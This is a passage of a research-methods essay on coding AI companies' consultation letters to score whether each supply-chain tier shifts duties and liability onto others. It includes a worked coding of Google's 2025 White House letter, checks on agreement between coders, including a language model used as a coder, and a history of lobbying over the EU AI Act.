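The best starting point for classifying an association is its membership list on the date of the letter. A researcher can assign each member to a tier and put the association in the same tier as its members if, say, three-quarters of them share one. A hospital association would then count as a deployer. A general software association might have developers, cloud providers and integrators among its members, and should count as mixed. The three-quarters threshold is arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before reading any letters and check whether a different threshold changes the result.

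Counting an association's members gives a start-up the same weight as a company that pays a large share of the budget, so it is useful to check who sits on the board as well. If small integrators make up most of the membership but developers and cloud providers hold most of the board seats, the association should be classed as mixed.

It is less clear whether associations and companies belong in the same comparison. Tallberg and colleagues found that the two had comparable preferences about how strict the law should be. But Tran and colleagues found that trade groups cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did at equal length, and suggested that companies and their associations might be dividing the work. A company could leave its most contentious demand to its association, and its own letter would then look milder than its real position. Researchers should therefore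 report associations separately first, and record which companies wrote both directly and through an association, because the two letters aren't independent evidence.

### Companies that didn't write and letters that nobody published

Companies choose whether to respond to a consultation, and those with the most to lose have the strongest reason to do so. Suppose nine out of ten developers respond but only 20 out of 1,000 hospitals. The letters would represent the developers' tier fairly well, but they would show the views of only those few hospitals that cared enough to respond and could afford the staff to do it.

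Tallberg and colleagues couldn't measure this bias because nobody knew how many organisations had a stake in the policy. They also acknowledge that some organisations may have used other channels. For example, a developer that can meet a minister privately may not need to send a letter.

Researchers should list the companies in each tier before checking which ones sent letters, so that silent companies are counted too. Developers of major foundation models are few enough to list in full. For deployers, researchers could adapt the sampling method of Saeri and colleagues, who took the world's 100 largest publicly traded companies and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They could sample hospitals and banks separately, for example, and then report what share of companies in each tier sent their own letter, wrote only through an association, or stayed silent. A silent company should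 get no score, because a zero would record its opinion as neutral.

Many deployers probably never submit a letter. Saeri and colleagues estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk in their public documents. Those documents weren't comment letters, but a bank that writes to a regulator about AI liability may well be unusual among banks.

Some companies' letters are never made public. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that Australia received 510 submissions to its 2023 consultation on responsible AI and published 447, with some respondents asking for confidentiality. Canada doesn't publish comments, for privacy reasons. Other letters are published without the author's identity, so they can't be assigned to a tier. In a 2024 American consultation on openly released models, 81 of the 326 commenters were anonymous, and in the EU's 2020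 consultation more than a third of all responses didn't identify the respondent.

Researchers can sometimes recover missing letters. Tran and colleagues made freedom of information requests for 146 comments that American agencies hadn't posted. A British collection may have to rely on letters that companies posted themselves. Companies have a reason to post letters that will please customers and to avoid publicizing those that ask for customers to be liable, so such a collection may understate how hard suppliers push to make their customers responsible. Researchers should state how many letters the authority received and how many they could read, for each tier if possible.

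No existing collection meets all of these conditions. The letters discussed below are chosen examples, not a representative sample, so they can show how companies in each tier argue but not how common each argument is.

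## Scoring which tier a letter wants to hold responsible

In March 2025 Google sent the White House a 12-page letter about the planned AI Action Plan. Most of the letter concerns energy, export controls, copyright, government purchasing and foreign trade barriers. One paragraph, on page 11, deals directly with who should be held responsible for an AI system. To compare letters like this one, researchers have to find the relevant passages in each and code them by the same rules.

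### What to count

The unit scored should be one statement that assigns a duty or liability. A whole letter is too large, since a company may treat duties and liability differently. Two recent American projects also used small units. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) divided environmental rules into single obligations, each with an actor, a binding word such as "must", an action and its object. *DOCKET* divided comments into separate claims, including five from one comment by the American Civil Liberties Union.

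A sentence can contain several statements. "Developers should test their models and deployers should monitor them" contains two because it assigns duties to two tiers. A list of similar tasks for one tier counts as one statement. A demand that appears in both the summary and the body of a letter counts once, so that companies that write summaries don't get double weight.

For each statement, the coder fills in five fields:

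| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Quote | The exact words and the page |
| Recipient | The tier that would carry the duty or liability, or someone outside the four tiers, such as an end user |
| Spared tier | Any tier that the author wants to relieve of it |
| Kind | Liability; testing before release or use; monitoring, which includes managing risks in use; or information, such as documentation and warnings |
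| Condition | Any "if" that the author attaches |

The coder doesn't need to know the author's tier. Another researcher can compare the recipient with the separate list of tiers and work out the direction:

- *Accepting*: the author's own tier receives the duty or liability.
- *Away*: another tier receives it, or the author asks to spare its own tier and leave another to answer.
- *Shared*: the author's tier and another tier both receive it.
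- *Neutral*: the author proposes a general rule for allocating responsibility without naming a tier.

Sometimes a company opposes a duty on its own tier and doesn't want anyone else to have it either. The coder should record that but leave it out of the score, because the company is asking for less regulation, which companies in any tier might do.

Statements of fact and descriptions of current practice don't count unless the author bases a demand on them. A developer that writes "we already publish test results" hasn't accepted a duty to keep publishing them. Coders should also check who would have to act. Fan and Yao checked 66 obligations that their software had extracted and rejected three, all because it had treated sentences that allowed the environmental regulator to publish something as if they bound companies. Similarly, "regulators should publish guidance for deployers" places no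 duty on deployers.

### The direction score

The direction score summarises the coded statements in one number:

direction score = (away − accepting) ÷ (away + accepting + shared + neutral)

A score of +1 means every allocating statement moves responsibility away from the author's tier, and −1 means the author accepts responsibility in every one. A score of 0 could mean that a company made equally many demands in each direction or that it proposed only shared duties, so researchers should publish the counts next to the score.

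The counts also show how much evidence supports each score. A letter with a single allocating statement can only score +1, 0 or −1. Suppose one hospital's letter makes a single demand, which moves responsibility away and scores +1, and another's makes 40 statements and scores 0.1. The average of the two letters is 0.55, but pooling their 41 statements gives about 0.12. Averaging treats each company equally, which suits a question about companies, but researchers should check whether the result holds without letters that have fewer than, say, three statements.

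Political scientists have long placed parties on a left-right scale in a similar way, by counting the sentences of each type in their manifestos. *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) criticised scales based on relative frequencies and proposed a logarithmic one. For comment letters, that would be the natural logarithm of (away + 0.5) ÷ (accepting + 0.5), where adding 0.5 prevents division by zero.

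Neutral statements move the direction score towards zero but don't change the logarithmic score. A letter with two statements moving responsibility away, one accepting it and one neutral has a direction score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.51. If the company adds four more neutral principles, only the direction score changes, falling to 0.125. Using the direction score therefore means treating a company that writes mostly about shared or neutral arrangements as having a milder position. That seems reasonable, but a company can easily add general principles to a letter, so both scores are worth calculating.

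### Coding Google's paragraph

The paragraph in Google's response to the White House's request for information (2025) is in a section on approaches the United States should promote abroad. In the paragraph's heading, Google calls for "clear and differentiated obligations", but only "where necessary". It then asks any government that regulates high-risk AI to set out the roles of developers, deployers and end users. Google doesn't assign responsibility to any of them, so the request doesn't count.

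The rest of the paragraph contains four statements that allocate responsibility. In this coding, Google counts as a foundation model developer, although it is also a large cloud provider.

| Google's position | Recipient | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has most control over a step should answer for it, including any liability | Depends on the step | Liability | Neutral |
| Deployers will often be best placed to manage and monitor risks in use | Deployer | Monitoring | Away |
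| Developers should not answer for misuse by customers or end users | Customers and end users, by implication | Liability | Away |
| Developers should give deployers the documentation they need to comply with the rules | Developer | Information | Accepting |

Two statements move responsibility away, one accepts it and one is neutral, so the score is (2 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25. The paragraph's sentence about how little developers can see of their models' use gets no code of its own because it is an argument for the other statements.

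Google's overall score of 0.25 suggests only a slight lean downstream because it averages statements that point in opposite directions. Scored separately, liability gets +0.5, from one statement that moves it away from Google and one neutral statement. Monitoring gets +1 and information gets −1. Testing has no score because the paragraph doesn't assign it. Google accepts a duty to provide documents and wants others to monitor the system and answer for its misuse, which is what the cost argument predicts for a developer.

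Even the −1 for information overstates Google's willingness to provide it. Google offers documentation so that deployers can carry out their own duties, but in the next paragraph it opposes mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy a model or show attackers how to get round its protections. It prefers model cards and technical reports, which it says are already an industry norm. The codebook excludes the objection to disclosure from the score because Google doesn't ask anyone else to take on the duty.

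Other people could reasonably code the same text differently, and with so few statements each choice matters:

| Coding choice | Score |
|---|---|
| The coding above | 0.25 |
| Treat "best placed" as a statement of fact and leave it out | 0 |
| Leave out the control principle | 0.33 |
| Count the objection to broad disclosure duties as moving responsibility away | 0.40 |
| Treat the control principle as moving responsibility away, because of the examples that follow | 0.50 |
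| Classify Google as a cloud provider | 0.75 |

The last row is the hardest to score. If Google is classed as a cloud provider, its call for developers to supply documentation assigns a duty to another tier. Google then accepts no responsibility in the paragraph, even though it is also a developer and would have to write the documentation. For a company with several roles, researchers should check whether a duty assigned to "another tier" would fall on a different part of the same company.

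Google mentions developers, deployers and end users but has no separate word for integrators, so "deployers" could include both a medical software company and the hospital that buys its product. This doesn't affect Google's score, since both are downstream of it. But if an integrator wrote the same sentence, the coder would have to decide whether it was accepting the duty or passing it to its customers. The coder should record the author's word and the tier it probably refers to, and note any doubt.

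This score applies only to this paragraph of Google's letter. A coder scoring the whole letter would also have to consider Google's preference for regulating specific applications, its opposition to regulatory checkpoints on model development, and its proposal that developers of the most capable models work with their home government on testing. Google describes the testing proposal as an international norm and never asks for a legal duty, so the coder should record it without a score, even though it looks like an acceptance of responsibility.

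### Empty phrases, selective examples and silence

A statement about responsibility should count only if a regulator could turn it into a rule that names who must do what. "Developers and deployers should each test the system before it is used on patients" passes this check and counts as shared. "Responsibility should be shared across the AI ecosystem" should not count at all, because no company could tell from it what to do. A letter with two statements moving responsibility away and none accepting it scores +1, but if the coder also counts six empty phrases as shared, the score falls to 0.25.

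Neutral principles are harder to score because the bias may be in the examples. Google's control principle could place heavy duties on developers, who control the training data, the model's design and its updates, but Google illustrates it with the developer's lack of control over customers. The principle should still be scored as neutral, because the two statements that follow it already count as moving responsibility away, and giving it the same code would count the same bias twice. Coders can separately note which steps the author uses as examples. If developers as a group cite only the steps that deployers control, and deployers cite only training and design, that is useful evidence about how companies use the principle, even though it doesn't affect the score.

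A letter that assigns no responsibility should get no score, just as a company that sent no letter gets none. Researchers should score full letters, because a summary can omit the relevant passage. Google's short summary of its letter covers energy, export controls, research, state laws, procurement and trade but leaves out the paragraph on responsibility, so anyone who coded the summary would have nothing to score.

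Publishers can also create gaps in a letter. NITRD, the federal programme that published the responses to the White House's request, tried to remove proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal information from them. A coder who finds a visible deletion near a passage about liability should mark the letter as incomplete.

### Do two coders agree?

The choices in Google's paragraph show why one person's coding isn't enough. Two people should code the same letters independently, and then calculate how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because coders who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

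kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders classify 100 statements and agree on 80. Each codes 60 statements as "away", 20 as "accepting" and 20 as "shared or neutral". If they had assigned categories at random at these rates, they would both have chosen "away" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and each of the other two categories 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance agreement is 36% + 4% + 4% = 44%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.64.

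Now suppose that each coder puts 90 statements in "away" and five in each of the other categories, and that they again agree on 80. Chance agreement is now 81.5%, so kappa is −0.08. All 80 agreements could be on "away", with the coders never agreeing on an accepting or shared statement. This could easily happen with comment letters if most companies want to move responsibility elsewhere.

By a common convention, a kappa above 0.6 counts as substantial agreement and one above 0.8 as almost perfect. Fan and Yao required at least 0.70 for their hardest distinction, whether an agency had changed an obligation in substance or only in wording, and they reached 0.82. They fixed their written rules before coding, worked separately, and kept their software's answers off the coding sheets. But both coders had designed the study, and two strangers with only the written rules might have agreed less often.

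Researchers scoring comment letters should measure agreement between coders at two stages: finding the statements that assign responsibility, and classifying them. Finding them may be harder. When Tran and colleagues had four people mark citations in a small sample of comments on AI, kappa was 0.71 for locating the citations and 1.00 for classifying them by type. A citation is much easier to spot than a demand about responsibility. Measuring agreement only on statements that both coders found will overstate how reliable the scores are.

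Disagreements between coders usually reveal gaps in the codebook, so it will need revising. The codebook for the dataset in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) went through 14 major versions as difficult cases came up. Revision is harmless if the coders then recode the earlier letters and measure agreement again on letters that weren't used to make the changes. Otherwise, the new rules may fit only the examples the coders had already discussed.

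### Using a language model as a coder

A language model can cheaply code the thousands of letters that a large docket can contain. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on interpreting social media posts. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels about 97–99% of the time, and several top models could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But the test included only posts on which three stronger models had all agreed, which would tend to exclude the kind of ambiguity that is common in comment letters about liability.

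Accuracy on real comments depends heavily on the task. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on an American proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models were 91–96% accurate at identifying whether a commenter supported the proposal, but 41–70% accurate at choosing the main argument from a list of 17 categories written by experts. Mistral Medium was the best at identifying support and opposition in the open-ended test and the worst at identifying arguments. Najera and colleagues checked accuracy against only 150 comments, and they note that more than one reading of a comment may be reasonable.

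The closest available figures for coding a statement that allocates responsibility come from Fan and Yao, who asked a model whether a comment addressed a particular obligation and what position it took. The model's agreement with human coders, measured as kappa, was 0.82 on the first question and about 0.70 on the second. Coding an allocating statement is probably between these two tasks in difficulty, because it requires more than a yes or no, but a single statement has fewer possible readings than a whole comment. Fan and Yao also tried a simpler program that compared the wording of two texts to detect changes in substance, and its kappa was only 0.14. Similar wording would be an equally poor guide to which tier a statement holds responsible, since "developers should indemnify deployers" and "deployers should indemnify developers" use the same words to make opposite demands.

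Models may also recognise some directions more easily than others. In *Stakeholder Suite*, Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues (2025) had a model classify arguments about an energy project. They measured its performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. For arguments attributed to particular organisations or people, the model scored 0.94 on opposing arguments, 0.73 on neutral ones and 0.63 on supportive ones. If models are similarly weak at recognising when a company accepts responsibility, the direction scores will be biased.

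Such errors can matter even when overall accuracy is high. Suppose 100 of 200 statements move responsibility away, 50 accept it and 50 are shared or neutral. The correct score is 0.25. A model with 90% accuracy makes 20 errors. If it codes 20 accepting statements as away, the score rises to 0.45, and if it makes the opposite mistake 20 times, the score drops to 0.05. If a model made one mistake mainly on developers' letters and the other mainly on hospitals' letters, it could make the scores show a difference between tiers that doesn't exist.

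A model may also give the right answer without using the codebook. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping the definitions of different labels, giving "rally", for example, the definition of another kind of protest. On a set of American protest reports, the small model Mistral-7B kept to the label's original meaning 56% of the time and followed the new definition only 11% of the time. Further training on human-coded examples made the tested models more likely to keep the original meanings. These models were small or older, and current ones may follow definitions better. But a model may still choose the "shared" label for a letter that mentions "shared responsibility", even though the codebook excludes phrases that assign no responsibility.

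Researchers can run the same swap test on their own model, or replace the category names with letters and see whether the results change. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, recommend testing in stages, starting with checks that need no human-coded examples and moving on to accuracy and robustness. It also helps to make the model give an exact quote for every code. Bertaglia and colleagues did this for responses to a European consultation, and 99.1% of the model's quotes matched the source. They also told the model to return nothing when a passage had no relevant topic, which it did for about a third of passages. A matching quote shows that the company wrote the words, but a person still has to check that the model coded them correctly.

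That check should be blind. *DOCKET* reports that a person reviewed 102 of its models' labels and upheld 97, but could see each label while deciding. In a separate blind check of 52 pairs of claims, the model and the person agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Researchers should also check answers that the model is less sure about. When Tran and colleagues used a model to classify sources that simpler rules couldn't identify, 620 of the 623 answers they checked were correct. But all the checked answers came from the half that the model had rated as high-confidence, and people coded the other half by hand.

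For comment letters, a sensible test would be to hand-code about 200 statements in total, drawn from every tier, without seeing the model's answers. If only 20 of them accept responsibility, a measured accuracy of 90% on that category would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the sample should include extra statements that accept responsibility or describe it as shared. The coders should also read some letters in full, including ones where the model identified no statements, because they can't find what it missed by checking only its output. Running two or more models and having a person review the statements they score differently would catch further errors, but not those that all the models make. If the model's accuracy differs between tiers, researchers should hand-code the letters from the tier where it is less accurate before comparing any scores.

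## Letters to the European Union

The EU's AI Act has to assign every duty it creates to a company, so letters to the EU are often more specific about responsibility than Google's paragraph to the White House. While lawmakers were drafting the Act, companies sent them replacement wording for individual clauses. Companies posted some of these proposals online, and campaigners obtained others through freedom of information requests.

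### How the AI Act divides duties

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and the company that sells the software built it on another company's general model. The Act, which became law in 2024, classes this use of AI as high-risk and divides the main duties as follows:

| Role in the Act | Company in the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
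| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Model developer, if the model is powerful enough | All of the above, and also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Software company | Manage risks, check data quality, document and test the product, design it for human oversight and confirm that it complies before selling it |
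| Deployer | Employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and inform workers and applicants |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Because the Act calls both the developer and the integrator a "provider", a company that asks for relief for "providers" in its letter could mean either. The Act doesn't define a separate role for cloud providers. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's platform is still the model's provider.

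A company can also take on a role higher up the chain. Under Article 25, a deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants therefore takes on a provider's duties. The chatbot's supplier must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers had lobbied for the right to exclude uses in this way.

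Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if its changes used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the original took 9 × 10^24 calculations, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24. Adapting a model to read CVs might take 10^20, which is 30,000 times less than that threshold. A company that can't find out the original figure uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Few integrators will reach either level, so in practice they are responsible for their products, while the developer remains responsible for the model.

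### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, imposed no duties on general-purpose models. It based duties on a system's intended purpose, and a general model has no particular purpose until someone builds a product with it.

Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021), a summary of the company's submission on that draft, gives the example of a restaurant that buys a text analysis service. The restaurant might use it to find praise in customer reviews, which is harmless, or to search job applicants' CVs for keywords, which could affect their rights. Microsoft pointed out that suppliers often can't see which a customer is doing. It wanted accountability to go to "those closest to the potentially impacted citizens", and it asked for a new deployer role and for monitoring duties to be placed close to where a system is used. But it accepted that suppliers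 should be responsible for testing, transparency and governance procedures.

This is what the cost argument predicts for a developer, though Microsoft was arguably a cloud provider first at the time. It didn't present itself as neutral infrastructure. The industry association BSA, which Microsoft had founded, had come closer to doing so a year earlier. Its *AI for Europe* proposed giving responsibility to whoever could best identify and reduce a risk, and suggested adapting the controller and processor distinction to deployers and developers. Developers would then be the processors, who merely follow the deployers' instructions.

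EU governments, which negotiate laws in the Council, added general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in November 2021. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the French presidency of the Council proposed duties for providers of general-purpose AI in 2022, and the Czech presidency then went further, proposing to apply all the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways.

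The developers objected strongly. Much of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its report *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes a paper that Google sent the Commission in July 2022. Google wrote that general-purpose systems weren't high-risk in themselves, and that the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech presidency that nobody could comply with the high-risk requirements for a general tool without knowing its purpose.

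Schyns concludes that the companies wanted to leave compliance to those who deployed their models. The quotations support that conclusion, but a campaign group chose them, and it had little reason to quote passages in which a company accepted a duty. Microsoft's own summary from 2021 contains such a passage. Selected excerpts can therefore show that a company made a demand, but they can't be used to give it a direction score.

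In its white paper on the Act, which is available in full, OpenAI said that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company later told *TIME* that it had written to EU policymakers in September 2022 at their request, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU to avoid that its AI-powered tools be considered high risk*.

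The French text exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI argued that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse, because a company that never looked would have no reason to expect any. It proposed exempting a provider that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed how people might misuse the system and took reasonable steps to reduce the risks.

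This is a good argument about incentives, but it also shows a problem with the direction score, which counts statements without weighing how burdensome each duty would be. In one reasonable coding, the white paper has one statement that moves responsibility away from OpenAI, the exemption itself, because a company that built a high-risk product on GPT-3 would still have to comply. Three statements accept responsibility, for assessing misuse, reducing it, and taking measures such as watermarks against deepfakes. OpenAI offered these lighter duties in exchange for avoiding a much longer list, and it described misuse checks as something it already did, yet the score of (1 − 3) ÷ 4 = −0.5 makes it look eager to take on duties.

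OpenAI also undermined an argument that other suppliers relied on. Microsoft had written that suppliers often can't see how customers use their services. But OpenAI explained that providing GPT-3 over the internet let it review sign-ups, supervise use and stop repeated abuse, so how much a developer can see depends partly on how it chooses to sell its model.

### What small integrators asked for

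The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies. Many companies of this kind build products on models they couldn't afford to train. In the second half of 2022, the alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* called for providers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to make those systems conform to EU requirements "as much as possible" before selling them.

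The Alliance went through the draft Act article by article and argued that small companies couldn't meet the data rules in Article 10 because they would have no access to the source data. It said they also couldn't write the full technical documentation under Article 11, build accuracy and robustness into someone else's model under Article 15, or guarantee that the developer had managed risk and quality properly, as Articles 9 and 17 required.

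Its cost argument was that a handful of developers could do the work once, instead of hundreds of their customers each doing it. This least-cost avoider argument is fairly strong for anything that is the same in every product, such as the training data. It is weaker for problems that depend on the product, because a developer can't check in advance whether a model will rank applicants fairly in every recruitment tool that someone might build.

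Google and the Alliance each said that their own side could not meet the high-risk duties. Both could have been right, because Google didn't know what its AI would be used for and the small companies didn't know enough about the model. Cobbe and colleagues identified this problem with risk assessment in AI supply chains. Each side also drew the conclusion that suited it. Instead of first asking for a duty to share information, Google and Microsoft argued that the Act should not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk, and the Alliance argued that it should have to comply before it was sold.

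The Alliance's letter only partly fits the prediction for integrators. The Alliance pushes responsibility upstream for the expected reason, but doesn't ask for deployers to answer for misuse. The letter therefore fails the stricter test, which requires both demands in the same letter. It scores +1 because it contains one clear demand about who should bear responsibility, or 0 if the coder decides that asking developers for "a fair share of the burden" describes a shared duty.

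Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, also warned that the burden of compliance might fall on small companies adapting general-purpose systems. It noted that the proposed definitions covered not only systems like GPT-3 but also many ordinary pre-trained models sold through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cloud providers therefore had more at stake in this argument than the attention to famous models suggested.

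Not every group that spoke for small companies agreed with the Alliance. In September 2022 BSA organised a letter urging the EU to reject the new proposals, arguing that they would burden developers of all sizes and deprive users of AI tools. The Alliance's secretary general told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had asked some businesses in its network to sign, and that the Alliance had advised them not to. Allied for Startups signed the letter. Schyns reports that its sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

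Allied for Startups replied that its sponsors have no vote, that it forms its positions with its member associations, and that the proposed duties would cover many European start-ups too. A start-up that trains a general model has a developer's interests, so the group's signature doesn't prove that its sponsors decided its position.

### Settling it by contract

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, proposed that the companies settle responsibility among themselves. In late 2022 it called for assigning the right responsibilities to the right company, with flexibility to set them in contracts. A year later, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), issued with national trade associations, asked that the Act let companies "allocate responsibilities among them".

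Members in every tier can support DIGITALEUROPE's proposal because it doesn't name anyone. It would count as neutral under the codebook, but it would not affect all members equally. A large developer could use its bargaining power to pass duties on to a small integrator, which could seldom pass them back. The proposal would have given large suppliers much of what they wanted, even though DIGITALEUROPE didn't ask for any duty to fall on their customers.

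The associations cited an estimate that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to comply with the Act for one AI product, and used it to argue for lighter rules generally. The DIGITAL SME Alliance was also worried about small companies' costs, but it concluded that those companies' suppliers should do more of the work, which an association can't easily ask for when its members include the suppliers.

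Parliament tried to address the bargaining problem. Its version of the Act would have stopped companies from enforcing unfair terms that they had imposed on a small business or start-up supplying or buying AI components. The final Act omits this rule, but it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider still has to answer to the regulator, whatever the contract gives it.

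### Arguing over the details in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the AI Act became much less likely to exempt general-purpose models. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position with duties for all foundation models, whatever their use. Companies then argued less about whether developers should have duties and more about which developers should have them and what those duties should be.

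The change is clearest in Microsoft's papers. In autumn 2022 Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. By September 2023 it welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach", but asked lawmakers to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. In October it wanted the Act to focus on only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers from the Swedish government and quotes them in *Byte by byte*.

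The campaign group interpreted the September papers as another attempt to put the burden on deployers, but the quoted demands don't quite show that. Removing outside experts lightens a developer's duty without giving the work to anyone else. Under the codebook, Microsoft was mostly asking for less regulation. The October position would even have kept duties on the most powerful models, including those of Microsoft's partner OpenAI.

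Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) rejects a tier of rules for general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with very many users. For the most advanced models, it proposes a code of practice that the Commission would write with industry and AI experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported that Google had called for lawmakers to reject a different tier, the one for advanced foundation models. Unless the group was quoting another version, its summary made Google sound more hostile to regulation than it was.

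Even so, Google wanted to keep its duties light. It proposed limiting the rules on general-purpose AI to high-risk uses and leaving the details of risk assessment for advanced models to voluntary codes. It accepted that the law could require a developer to have an approach to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke faults in a model, and to disclose its methods. But it opposed a duty to share the results, without which a software company might not know which faults the developer had found.

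The European DIGITAL SME Alliance responded to the same negotiations in December 2023 with *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. It asked for an outside body to assess very large foundation models, arguing that their developers would otherwise pass compliance on to smaller companies. It proposed identifying these models by computing power, number of end users and number of business users.

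Google had rejected all of these measures two months earlier. It pointed out that two models could use the same computing power even though only one had gone through careful safety testing, and that a model with few users could do great harm if those users made decisions in a critical sector. It preferred to test what a finished model could do. This is a convincing argument about risk, but the Alliance was also concerned with market power, and the number of businesses that depend on a model is a sensible measure of that.

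The Alliance also wanted lighter treatment for small and medium-sized companies that train foundation models. Its president argued that the law should regulate foundation models only if they dominate the market. The Alliance also represents small developers, and its requests depended at least as much on company size as on tier. If only tier had mattered, it would have asked for duties on every developer.

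Negotiators reached a deal that month. Developers avoided the high-risk list and compulsory assessment by an outside body, but they now had to document every general-purpose model for the companies building on it. They also had to test the strongest models, which were presumed to be in that group based on computing power, despite Google's objections. Integrators kept most of the duties the Alliance had called impossible, but they gained a legal right to some of the information they needed.

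### The Code of Practice

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and nearly 400 organisations took part. Developers also had workshops with the people leading the drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that fifteen of the companies invited to these workshops, almost half, were American. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

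A group of developers objected to the second draft in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. The paper doesn't name the companies that endorsed it, but Google's German subsidiary listed it in Germany's public lobby register. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) show that the paper was sent to the German digital ministry on 25 February 2025.

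By this stage the developers accepted that the Act applied to them and wanted their duties to stop at the model. One draft measure would have required them to use licence terms to ensure that customers evaluated their own AI systems. The developers called enforcing such terms burdensome and impractical, and wrote that lawmakers had "ultimately rejected" liability for what happens downstream. But a developer could have a duty to get customers to test their systems without having to compensate anyone for a customer's mistakes.

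This objection is in tension with a request from September 2023, when about fifteen associations asked lawmakers to let developers prohibit high-risk uses or limit their liability for other companies' actions, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*. Developers would then use contract terms to protect themselves while objecting to a duty to enforce terms that protect other people. The two papers may come from different companies, so this doesn't prove that any one company was inconsistent. It does suggest that developers can present their control over customers as larger or smaller to suit their argument.

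The developers had a better case on monitoring. They opposed logging downstream use because they often can't access business customers' data, and suggested offering customers scanning tools to run themselves. This follows the control principle reasonably well. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper, also proposed keeping duties at the level of the model, but accepted that a developer should investigate problems that integrators and deployers report. Such a duty would suit the small companies that the DIGITAL SME Alliance represents.

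The developers wrote that the risks of overfitting are "better mitigated downstream", a position that was harder to justify by control. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely and may reproduce them. This happens during training, which only the developer controls, so the control principle clearly doesn't support the developers' position. The least-cost argument could support it, because a filter on the finished product may be cheaper than retraining a model.

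Developers also became less willing to share documentation once the draft specified what it should contain. The joint paper proposed replacing a description of all tests and their results with a general statement about testing, because the details could reveal trade secrets. As predicted, developers accept a duty to document their models, but only in principle, and they argue for a version that may give other companies little information.

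Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue that large-scale, illegal discrimination should be an optional risk, which developers wouldn't always have to assess, and concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions. Coordination is very likely, since developers had drafted at least one joint paper, and it isn't improper for companies to write together. A comparison of tiers should count the shared passages only once. The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list.

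In July 2025 Google announced that it would sign the Code, despite concerns about copyright, delays and trade secrets. OpenAI also planned to sign, but Meta refused, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies in the same tier made different decisions even though their objections were broadly similar. The Code is also a weak test of whether a company's tier predicts its stance, because it concerned only developers' duties. None of the papers here shows what integrators wanted from the same draft.

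### Large companies that use AI

The best-known European example runs counter to the prediction that deployers will ask for more duties on developers. In 2023, 150 European companies signed an open letter against Parliament's plans for foundation models, warning that companies "developing and implementing" them would face disproportionate costs and liability risks. One of the letter's initiators was René Obermann, chairman of the aircraft maker Airbus, which would normally count as a deployer.

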